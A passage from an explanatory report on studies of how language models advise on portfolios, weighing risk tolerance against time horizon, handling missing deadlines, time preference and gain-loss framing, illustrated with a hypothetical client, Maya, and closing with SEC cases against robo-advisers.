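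We can judge whether 11.8 per cent is low by comparing it with the figure for a hypothetical adviser who treats short horizons as the earlier calculations suggest. Clients in the shortest band get 15 per cent in shares, the top of the range for Maya's deposit. Everyone else gets 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on risk tolerance. If all the bands and risk levels are equally common, the timeline alone explains about half of the variation in this adviser's recommendations, and risk tolerance alone explains just over a third. Half is far more than 11.8 per cent, so GPT-4o cannot have been following a rule like this one.

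### What web search changed

Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search. The models almost never searched unless the prompt required it, so the prompt told them to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. The weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's allocation to cash fell from 82 to 42 per cent. The effect on shares was much smaller, and for GPT-5.4 Mini the weight rose.

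The surrogates for GPT-4o also became less accurate for most product classes. Ross and Lo take this as a sign that the model was using more facts about each client. But search results could also have changed the portfolios in ways unrelated to the client, which would make them harder to predict too.

All four models built better-diversified portfolios when they searched, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. GPT-5.4's average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 means two clients' portfolios have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. A client who needs cash in three years gains little from better diversification if the portfolio also becomes more like every other client's.

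### Does relying on one answer make advice unsuitable?

Putting most of the weight on one fact about the client can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, GPT-4o gave 84 per cent of the weight to whether the client had an education goal. These accounts include college savings plans, which are of little use to someone with no education to pay for, so a sensible adviser would also rely mainly on this fact.

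Christian Fieberg and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found the same reliance on risk tolerance. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg's team considered this reliance broadly appropriate given portfolio theory. Merton's formula partly supports that view, since risk aversion is the only fact about the client it includes, but it doesn't account for a fixed bill such as Maya's deposit.

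Ross and Lo reply that suitability covers both willingness and capacity to take risk, and that the models respond almost entirely to willingness. This is a better objection than saying the models rely on too few facts, because a model that weighs ten facts evenly could still put Maya's deposit into shares, and one that relies heavily on her deadline could choose the right portfolio.

The invented clients also limit the conclusion. Ross and Lo drew the traits almost independently to separate the effect of each. This can produce a 75-year-old with a timeline of more than thirty years, or someone who earns $15,000 a year and has $8 million in savings. A human adviser would question such a profile, but the models had to allocate the money. The weights also depend on the mix of clients. If a firm's customers are nearly all saving for retirement, the timeline will explain little of the difference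 between their portfolios, even if the model handles it perfectly.

Suitability depends on the individual client, so a weight averaged over 1,000 clients can't identify who received a bad portfolio. A more direct test would send a model both versions of Maya and compare the results. Ross and Lo's evidence still shows that GPT-4o gave too little weight to the time horizon to protect short-term savers reliably. It doesn't show this for GPT-5.4, and it covers no models from other companies.

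*One Advisor for the Whole World* gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's language. The advice was nearly uniform, although the explanations referred to local conditions. The models also failed to account for the household's assets and debts when the prompt stated them. A firm that has to write suitability reports therefore can't assume that a fact affected the portfolio just because the model's explanation mentions it.

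### Newer models and a larger role for the horizon

Agliata and Hasso (2026) found in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* that the horizon mattered much more. In May 2026, they asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 about each of 1,000 client profiles five times. Each client had $200,000 to invest, a horizon of 5, 15 or 30 years, and a goal of retirement, education or a house deposit. The model had to choose a portfolio with 30, 60 or 90 per cent in shares and the rest in bonds.

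The researchers fitted a statistical model to each set of choices, then removed one fact at a time to see how much worse it fitted. The table gives the resulting test statistic. A larger number means the fact contributed more, but the numbers are not percentages of the total.

| Fact removed | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
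| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |

The horizon ranks second in all three models, far ahead of the factors below it. The newer models may be better at using it, and GPT-5.4's more even weights are consistent with that. The task was also easier, with three portfolios instead of 20 products and exact years instead of bands. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

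All three models were less likely to recommend a riskier portfolio for a house deposit than for retirement, even when the time horizon was the same. For a client with an even chance of a riskier portfolio when saving for retirement, changing only the goal to a house deposit would lower that chance to about 7 per cent with GPT 5.5, 14 per cent with Gemini and just under 40 per cent with Claude.

This test still can't show whether a model would advise Maya well in version A. The shortest horizon tested was five years, and the safest portfolio available held 30 per cent in shares, twice the maximum suitable for her. The prompt left out cash as an option and barred the model from refusing. The test also combined client traits at random, as Ross and Lo's study did, so some clients were 62 and saving for a house deposit due in thirty years.

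Each model gave the same recommendation all five times for 83 to 92 per cent of profiles, so a client who repeated the question would usually get the same answer. Asking a different model was more likely to change the answer, since the three models' usual choices agreed for only 73 per cent of profiles. Claude tended to move clients from the most cautious portfolio to the middle one. For a single 45-year-old with moderate risk tolerance, a $300,000 salary and thirty years until retirement, the estimated chance of being recommended the riskiest portfolio was 4 per cent with GPT 5.5, 17 per cent with Claude and 37 per cent with Gemini.

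The models recommended less risk to older clients even when the time horizon stayed the same. This is defensible, because an older client usually has fewer future earnings to make up for losses. Differences by gender and ethnicity are harder to justify. Claude recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, and Gemini recommended slightly more cautious ones to clients whose names suggested they were not white.

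### Advice over a working life

People who consult a chatbot rarely give it a tidy profile. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a language model, and kept 952 sets. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

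The researchers used these messages to simulate 1,000 lives from age 22 to a maximum of 90, with pay rises, job losses and uncertain investment returns. Every year, the program picked a message from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 wrote the advice, a smaller model turned it into amounts to spend and invest, and the simulated person followed the advice exactly. The model had no memory of earlier years.

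The advice was compared with a life-cycle model, which calculates how a person should spend, save and invest over a lifetime, given uncertain pay and returns. The advice broadly moved people towards what the model recommends. The survey respondents held about 30 per cent of their money in shares, and a third held no shares. Simulated people who followed the advice every year held about 65 per cent in shares on average, nearly all of it through diversified funds, and this percentage fell after about age 45. Almost all of them had more than $10,000 saved by age 30.

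GPT-5.2's advice fits the life-cycle model less well in the details. In that model, young people hold a high proportion of their savings in shares because most of their wealth is future pay. Under GPT-5.2's advice, the proportion started lower and rose until middle age, because people built up emergency savings first. It then fell more gently than in the life-cycle model.

Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated which preferences would make the advice optimal. The implied risk aversion was a moderate 5.3, compared with the 3 assumed for Maya. Economists express time preference as a yearly discount factor, normally just below 1, so that spending next year counts slightly less than spending now. GPT-5.2's advice implied an unusual factor of 1.034, as if spending counted for more the longer a person waited. The researchers suggest that the model may be setting high savings targets because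 people tend to fall short of them.

Much of the advice also followed rules of thumb. Thirty-one per cent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent. More than 98 per cent of retirement withdrawals were at or below 4 per cent of savings, which matches a popular rule among advisers. After a job loss, recommended spending fell by about half, roughly as much as income, although most people had savings to draw on.

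GPT-5.2 also mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone, which matters more for time horizons. When market returns changed the proportion of a portfolio in shares, its advice reversed almost none of that change. Suppose Maya in version B decides, twenty-seven years in, that she will retire on schedule and needs a fixed sum in three years. Most of her money is already invested by then, so advice about new savings would barely reduce her risk.

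A more structured prompt reduced some of these problems. The researchers gave the model every relevant figure and assumptions about returns and taxes, and told it to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99, round numbers became less common, and spending dropped less after a job loss. The model still didn't rebalance existing portfolios.

The main results in the study's July 2026 draft were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. These results concern retirement saving, because the simulated people were not planning to buy a house. They are therefore encouraging for Maya in version B, but the study did not test a case like version A.

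Men's messages led to higher recommended holdings of shares than women's. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap came from what men and women wrote, and the rest from the label alone.

### When the client gives no horizon

If nobody states a time horizon and the assistant doesn't ask, the advice rests on a default. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, looked for these defaults by giving three models a brokerage firm's questionnaire, with two questions about time horizon and five about risk tolerance. They told each model to suppose it was an individual investor, gave no other details, and repeated the questionnaire 100 times per model.

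The models nearly always answered as long-term investors. Of the 300 runs, only one gave a horizon of less than three years and six gave three to five years, all seven from GPT-4o. The models differed more on risk tolerance, where GPT-4o scored highest and Llama 3.1 lowest, with Gemini 1.5 Pro close to Llama.

When the prompt described the investor as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, GPT-4o assumed a longer time horizon, Gemini assumed a much shorter one, and Llama's assumption barely changed. Someone's appetite for risk is not evidence of when their rent, deposit or pension falls due. An assistant that inferred a missing horizon from risk appetite could change Maya's assumed deadline because she said she liked taking risks.

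Newer models have long since replaced all three, and answering a questionnaire as an imaginary investor is different from advising a client. The study shows how a default can arise, but not what current assistants assume.

An assistant that doesn't know when a client will need the money can also give conditional advice. In an example from Choukhmane and colleagues, a simulated 26-year-old asked where to put savings as interest rates fell, but didn't say when they would need the money. GPT-5.2 suggested index funds for money that could stay invested for at least five years, and savings accounts or government bonds for goals one to five years away. Maya could apply this advice correctly in either version.

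But the second model had to turn that answer into amounts, and it put about 70 per cent of the year's new savings into shares. Any product that invests automatically has to make the same kind of choice. If such a product put 70 per cent of Maya's $60,000 into shares in version A, the worst 1-in-100 outcome under the earlier assumptions would leave her with about $45,000 when the deposit was due. Asking her when the deposit is due would avoid this.

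### How human advisers compare

Human advisers are an imperfect standard. Bakshi and colleagues cite research by Stephen Foerster and colleagues (2017), who found that advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) reports an online experiment in which professionals and members of the public recommended how much a described investor should put into risky assets. Both groups responded to the investor's circumstances broadly in line with portfolio theory, and the professionals generally responded more strongly. But participants' own characteristics also affected their advice, and the professionals were influenced more than members of the public by their own risk aversion and income.

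Matthias Rumpf and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with professional and lay advisers. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the model responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as the human advisers did. Choukhmane and colleagues report that Rumpf's team also found substantial random variation in the models' recommendations.

A threefold difference could mean that models overreact or that people underreact. Under Merton's formula with the assumptions used for Maya, a client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 78 per cent in shares and one with a risk aversion of 6 should hold 26 per cent. A strong response is therefore reasonable if the adviser knows the client's true attitude, but a single questionnaire answer is a noisy measure of it. American households' actual holdings are closer to the human advisers' pattern. Bakshi and colleagues found that households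 one level apart on a four-level risk question differed by about 10 percentage points in shares, while the models' recommendations differed by 20 to 29.

Models can also be more cautious than people. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared the portfolios that professional advisers and language models recommended for described clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the models tested in research at its business school chose safer portfolios than the professionals. It estimates that this could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over twenty years, although human advisers' fees would use up much of the difference. That cost matters to Maya in version B. In version A, she needs a safer portfolio, and even a cautious model could put too much of her deposit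 into shares if it didn't know when she would need the money.

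## How wording changes the choices models make

Frame sensitivity is a change in a model's choice or advice when someone words the same facts differently. For example, one client might tell an assistant that an investment has a 60 per cent chance of making money, while another says it has a 40 per cent chance of not making any. The assistant shows frame sensitivity if it advises them differently.

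Researchers have tested whether wording changes the choices models make about time and risk. When models choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, their answers vary so much from test to test that it makes little sense to say a model has its own level of patience, although the strongest models follow a clearly stated deadline. When the choice involves risk, describing the options in terms of losses often changes a model's advice, usually by making it more cautious and very rarely by reversing it.

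### Choosing, assuming and advising

A researcher can test how patient a model is by asking which of two payments it would take itself, which one a client like Maya would take, or which one Maya should take. The answers can reasonably differ, just as a human adviser who spends every pay cheque can still tell clients to save and shouldn't assume that they share her habits. An assistant's own choices matter to Maya only if they affect what it assumes about her or recommends to her, but tests of time preference mostly measure only the choices.

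Time preference is also separate from time horizon. Maya's deposit date sets her horizon in version A. Her time preference is how much extra she would want for waiting, and an adviser can't work that out from the date.

### One choice in numbers

Economists usually express time preference as a discount rate. Suppose someone offers Maya $1,000 in one month or $1,250 in thirteen months. Waiting the extra year earns her 25 per cent. If her yearly discount rate is δ, a reward r that arrives d months after the sooner one is worth

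r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

to her at the date of the sooner one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the $1,250 is worth $1,136, so she waits. At 50 per cent it is worth $833, so she takes the $1,000. At exactly 25 per cent she doesn't mind which she gets. A researcher who offers many such pairs can therefore estimate someone's rate from the point at which they switch. The yearly discount factor, 1 / (1 + δ), carries the same information, and a rate of 25 per cent is a factor of 0.8.

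### Early models and the language of the question

This pair comes from *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023), one of the first large tests of models' time preference. Goli and Singh told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants and gave them choices between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The extra delay ranged from one month to three years, and the reward for waiting ranged from 5 to 200 per cent a year. They presented every pair in 22 languages.

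GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 per cent of the time on average, and offering more interest made almost no difference. GPT-4's choices did vary with the interest offered. When the choices were in English and in dollars, its estimated discount rate was 119 per cent a year, much higher than the 4 to 30 per cent found in comparable studies of people. At that rate, $1,000 received in a year is worth $457 today. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its share of later choices from 16 to 34.5 per cent.

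The models' choices also varied with the language of the question. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 5 per cent in Russian. Both models chose it somewhat more often in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special verb form. Some research reports the same pattern in people. GPT had translated the prompts itself, so differences in translation may explain part of the variation between languages.

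Both models are long obsolete, and newer ones can look impatient or patient depending on the task. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2's saving advice implied a discount rate of about minus 3 per cent. Since this advice was for other people, it doesn't show that GPT models have become more patient in their own choices.

### Telling a model to think about the future

A developer might try to control a model's time preference by adding an instruction. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another. Each model was given a list of eight choices between a small sum of money sooner and another small sum later, and had to give the number of the first question at which it would switch to the later sum. The list could register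 discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest measurable effect of the instruction was 0.33.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some of the other ten, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while the smaller Llama model's answers to a single question varied widely.

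These two models also adjusted to the role they were given. They favoured later rewards as a finance minister and sooner ones as a person living through a national disaster. When told to act as an AI, they chose as if they were future-oriented. Changing the person's country made no difference in any of the 12 models.

The rewards were worth about 20 cents, so the test is weak evidence of how a model would handle a house deposit. But it does show that a firm can't assume an instruction to favour clients' long-term interests will have the intended effect. If a model does respond to such instructions, one word in them can affect its choices more than anything the client says about herself.

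### Reasoning does not guarantee sensible patience

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) that models break fewer of the basic rules of rational choice when they reason before answering. But in their tests of time preference, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, required less compensation for a long delay than for a short one, even with reasoning switched on. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as is normal, although it discounted very little over short periods.

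The method of asking can change the result as much as the model does. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire designed for people, with 27 choices between money today and more money later. They told the two Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so the test measured a preference the model attributed to someone else. The questionnaire uses a different discounting formula, in which an amount A that arrives after D days is worth

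A / (1 + kD)

and a higher k means less patience. In the original human study, people who did not use drugs had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in thirty days worth $72 today. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B scored 0.0016, which makes it worth $95, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025. All four therefore looked far more patient than people.

The researchers then kept each sooner reward and delay fixed and varied the later reward until the Qwen models switched their choice. For Qwen3-4B, the switching points implied an average k of 0.076, thirty times its questionnaire score, and even the median of 0.018 indicated less patience than the human figure. When prompted to explain its reasoning before choosing, the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that cash today could meet immediate needs.

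Qwen3-4B's explanations also did not reliably match its choices. In the role of a heroin user in treatment, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Its explanations favored taking the $47 both times.

Qwen3-8B's version of the same person shows how an assumption about a client can go wrong. The heroin users in the human study discounted the future about twice as steeply as others, but when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions. It sometimes explained that waiting would help with recovery. Its answers reflected how such a person might want to behave. An assistant that filled a gap in Maya's profile in this way could assume that she is as patient as an ideal saver.

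### The deadline test

Discounting questions have no correct answer, because people may reasonably differ in patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test with a correct answer. The model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Most prompts added a deadline and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit by then. If the deadline is two years away, the model should take the $20,000, because the larger sum would arrive too late, whatever its size.

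The researchers gave 30 models 960 prompts. The prompts covered every combination of ten deadline conditions (nine deadlines from one month to fifty years, and no deadline), the three rewards, two ways of labelling the options, both orders of presentation and eight settings. The settings included a household head, a committee and an emphasis on long-term thinking. The researchers called a model coherent if it chose the $20,000 when the deadline was one, two or five years away.

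The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year reward, in per cent.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 50 | 82 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 53 | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 years | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| 50 years | 100 | 100 | 97 | 82 |
| None given | 96 | 99 | 94 | 88 |

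Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the small Qwen model that always answers without reasoning, chose the impossible reward about half the time. For deadlines of one to five years, it nearly always picked whichever option came first rather than guessing, so it chose the same reward in both orders for at most 6 per cent of the pairs. Its internal activity separated time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, so it encoded the deadline but did not base its choice on it.

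The leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI's o3) were 95 to 100 per cent coherent. Most open models of about Qwen3-4B's size or smaller scored below 50 per cent.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models reach their score with a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short option", without working out which reward would arrive in time. The test can't show whether this is right, because the later reward always came after exactly ten years, so the crude rule and the correct one give the same answers. A model that picked the payment date nearest the deadline would also score 100 per cent. An eight-year deadline would have revealed that method, because the model would have chosen the ten-year reward, which is closer to the deadline than the six-month one but comes too late.

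For Maya in version A, these results suggest that a leading model would reject a product that pays out only after ten years, provided her deadline is in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that it would reject shares, which she could sell on the day she needs the deposit, but at a price nobody can predict. The test also states the deadline as an explicit constraint beside the options, which a client in conversation may not do.

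### Long deadlines and missing ones

When the deadline is more than ten years away, both rewards arrive in time and the later one is much larger. To match even the smallest later reward, the $20,000 would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year for nine and a half years. With a fifty-year deadline, GPT-5.4 took the $20,000 in 18 per cent of cases, and its choice changed with the order of the options for 27 per cent of the pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also became sensitive to option order at twenty and fifty years, although Opus 4.7 remained consistent. A model that handles short deadlines perfectly can therefore be unreliable over the long horizons that matter in version B.

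Some models were also sensitive to order when the prompt gave no deadline. Haiku 4.5 always chose the ten-year reward when it came second, but did so 23 per cent of the time when it came first. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94 and 17 per cent. If Maya forgot to say when she needed her money, either model could favour a different option depending on which one she mentioned first. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose the ten-year reward in either order, but that default would be wrong for version A.

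Changing the setting also moved the share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points in some models. Most models chose more coherently when the prompt mentioned a committee or stressed trade-offs than when it presented the decision as a personal choice. A client asking about her own savings is closest to the personal-choice setting, which produced more mistakes.

### Rewording the horizon itself

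In 2026, Maya can describe the horizon in version B as "in 30 years", "in 2056" or "when I turn 64". All three give the same date, but the assistant needs to know today's date to interpret the second and Maya's age to interpret the third. The deadline test varies the horizon's length but always words it as a length of time. Goli and Singh also word their delays this way, in months, as do Mazyaki and colleagues, in weeks. Their results don't show whether a firm's assistant would treat Maya's three phrases alike.

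A direct test would give a model both versions of Maya's case with each horizon worded all three ways, and repeat every prompt to measure random variation. It would also need to ask the model how many years remain. If the model gives the wrong number, it has made an arithmetic mistake. If it gives the right number and still changes the portfolio between wordings, the wording itself has affected its advice.

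### Gains and losses

Researchers who study risk have been rewording questions for much longer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic pair of questions by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first question and gamble in the second.

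Bini and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 a set of such questions. On the six about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer on four of them, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. More capable models were therefore not automatically more consistent.

Clients asking for advice rarely present an assistant with two precise gambles. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic requests in FrameBench-HPS, a set of 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one scenario, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 per cent chance of a good financial result, the loss version gives a 40 per cent chance that the investment will not produce one, and a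 third version uses neutral wording. Each prompt ends by asking what the person should do, and the model must answer yes, no or uncertain, with a short explanation and ratings of risk and confidence.

With chances of success of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, this produced 2,880 prompts for each of seven models. The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 per cent of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 per cent of cases, and 98 per cent of the changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two moves towards caution made up 92 per cent of the changes.

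One old model, GPT-4o-mini, raises the average. It changed its answer in 63 per cent of cases, while the other six models ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33 per cent for GPT-5 and averaged about 27 per cent.

Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeating the same prompt changed the answer 7 per cent of the time, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it 34 per cent of the time. Human raters who didn't know which version they were reading judged that answers to the loss versions presented the action as riskier and pushed the user harder towards a particular course.

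Sixty of the 240 scenarios concern finance, but Zhang and colleagues do not report results for each field. The 32.4 per cent figure is an average over medical treatments, exams, settlements and investments, so financial advice could be more or less sensitive to wording than the average.

### Whether the advice should have stayed the same

The startup prompt leaves out nearly everything a suitability assessment needs, including how much the person could gain or lose, when they need the money, and whether they have debts. A careful adviser would ask about these before answering, and "uncertain" is the closest answer the format allows. On this view, the loss version does harm when it changes the model's answer from "uncertain" to "no", because the model rejects the investment without learning anything new about the person.

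Some sensitivity to wording is defensible. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about losing money than someone who mentions the chance of success, and worry is relevant to risk tolerance. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may sometimes reasonably vary when the prompt includes too little about the person's preferences. But wording is weak evidence of worry, since the client may be repeating a sentence from a website. An assistant that suspects Maya is worried can ask her how large a loss she would accept.

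### Why reasoning models pass one test and fail another

The FrameBench-HPS results seem to conflict with those of *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and gain or loss framing barely affected them. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were highly sensitive to that framing. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much of the difference between the groups.

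In FrameBench-HPS, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each changed their answers in 33 per cent of cases. Gemini's figure fell to 14 per cent with the conversational prompts.

A difference between the tasks can explain this. Ge and colleagues state every payoff and probability, so a model can calculate which option is better and ignore the wording. The startup prompt gives a probability but no payoffs, so a model can't make that calculation.

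The two studies also mean different things by framing. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when winnings become losses. For example, a model that maximises its average payoff should choose a 70 per cent chance of winning $100, worth $70 on average, over a sure $60. If both amounts become losses, it should choose the sure loss of $60. FrameBench-HPS describes the same investment in two ways, so the advice should not change.

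The available answers matter too. Someone choosing between two gambles can't answer "uncertain", but almost all the changes in FrameBench-HPS involved that answer. Without that option, the uncertain answers would have to become yes or no. Loss wording might push many of them towards no, so more than 0.6 per cent of answers could change.

Reasoning models can also be sensitive to other features of a prompt. Ge and colleagues found that all the models chose somewhat differently when given a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities, but the change was much larger in conversational models. Clients often judge a fund by its past returns, so this could affect investment advice. Tak and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it almost never gambled after a prompt told it to feel fear, whatever the odds.

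### Reading more before choosing

An assistant linked to Maya's accounts would know far more than the startup prompt reveals, and that information might make the wording matter less. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with six models that answered without reasoning. One of its four scenarios involves a $600,000 reserve fund. The safe option preserves $200,000 for certain, and the gamble has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of preserving the whole fund and otherwise loses it all. The loss version describes the same safe option as losing $400,000. Seven cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, and a model could read up to a set number of them before choosing.

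Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often under loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. With two cards, the gap shrank in all six models. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points without cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two but rose to 66 with four.

Part of the improvement may be unrelated to framing. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the safe option under either wording. The prompt was also formatted differently when no cards were available. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the remaining gap came from a scenario about deaths in a disease outbreak, which resembles a famous textbook problem. Without that scenario, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. More information may therefore help some models with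 financial choices, but a firm would have to test its own model.

The table sets out the differences between the three studies.

| Study | What the wording changed | Models | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chance of success or chance of failure | Seven, some of them reasoning models | Yes, no or uncertain | 32.4% of answers changed, 0.6% reversed |
| Ge and colleagues | Winnings or losses | 20, reasoning and conversational | One of two gambles | Little effect on reasoning models, a large one on conversational models |
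| Chandramouli and Gernand | Amount kept or amount lost | Six, answering without reasoning | Safe option or gamble | Safe choices 27 to 79 points rarer under loss wording, without cards |

Loss wording made models more cautious in the startup scenario, where it described the investment itself and made it look worse. It made them more willing to gamble in the reserve fund scenario, where it presented the safe option as a certain loss and made the gamble look like a way to avoid that loss.

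Both situations arise in ordinary advice. If Maya says a fund has a 40 per cent chance of not growing, an assistant may steer her away from it. If her shares have already fallen and she asks whether to "lock in" a $5,000 loss or wait for a recovery, the same assistant may encourage her to wait. In version A, waiting could cost her the deposit. None of these studies tested such a conversation, so this second effect is a plausible risk that they did not measure.

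### What reduces the effect

Zhang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the effect of wording on three models' answers across 32 scenarios. The first rewrote the prompt to state both probabilities, for example a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 40 per cent chance of not getting one. This reduced the share of answers that changed with the wording from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. The second kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and ignore how the prompt was phrased, which reduced the share only to 22.8 per cent.

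The first result is less surprising given that, after rewriting, the gain and loss versions contain the same sentence, so the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7 per cent is about what Zhang and colleagues found when they repeated a prompt. Rewriting removes the difference in wording before the prompt reaches the model, but the model itself stays as sensitive to wording as before. The method is still useful to firms because they can add a rewriting step in front of any model.

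Such a step works only if the software recognises that the client has stated a probability. If Maya says that her friend's company "might not make it", the software has no probability to rewrite. A model can also pass the consistency test while giving wrong advice, for example by telling version A to put her deposit into the startup under both wordings.

Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational, and that adding further helpful information to that instruction did not reduce its biases. Like the results of Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that changing the model's input is safer than instructing the model not to be influenced by the wording.

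A firm could apply the same approach to time horizons. Before asking the model for a portfolio, its software could turn "in 2056" or "when I turn 64" into a standard entry that gives the date and the number of years left, and ask Maya to confirm it. The software could also request each recommendation twice, with the options in opposite orders, and hold back any answer that changed. Neither step is backed by a test like the one FrameBench-HPS provides for probabilities, but both would cost the firm little, and the confirmation would also catch a horizon the assistant had misunderstood.

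## What regulators have penalised

Since 2018 the SEC has brought at least nine cases against robo-advisers and advisers that advertised AI, none of which involved a charge of misjudging a client's time horizon. It penalised the firms for misdescribing their software, failing to disclose conflicts of interest, leaving programming faults uncorrected for years, or lacking procedures that would have caught these problems. Regulators have also acted against firms over recommendations that didn't match clients' time horizons, but human brokers and advisers made those recommendations.

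All nine firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested those findings. The table lists the main cases.

| Firm | Year | Main fault | Harm the SEC reported | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | 2018 | Said it watched for trades that cancel a tax benefit, but did not | Smaller tax losses to deduct, with no dollar figure | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable | 2018 | Advertised the returns of a few successful accounts | None | $80,000 |
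| SoFi Wealth | 2021 | Moved clients into its parent company's funds without disclosing the conflict | Tax consequences for many clients | $300,000 |
| Schwab (three subsidiaries) | 2022 | Misdescribed how it chose the amount of cash in portfolios | Lower returns in most market conditions | $187 million |
| Betterment | 2023 | Ran a tax service less often and less widely than it said | About $4 million in lost tax benefits | $9 million |
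| Delphia | 2024 | Claimed to use AI that it did not have | None | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | Made false claims about AI and other services | None | $175,000 |
| Ally Invest | 2026 | Did not disclose why it held 30 per cent in cash | None | $500,000 |

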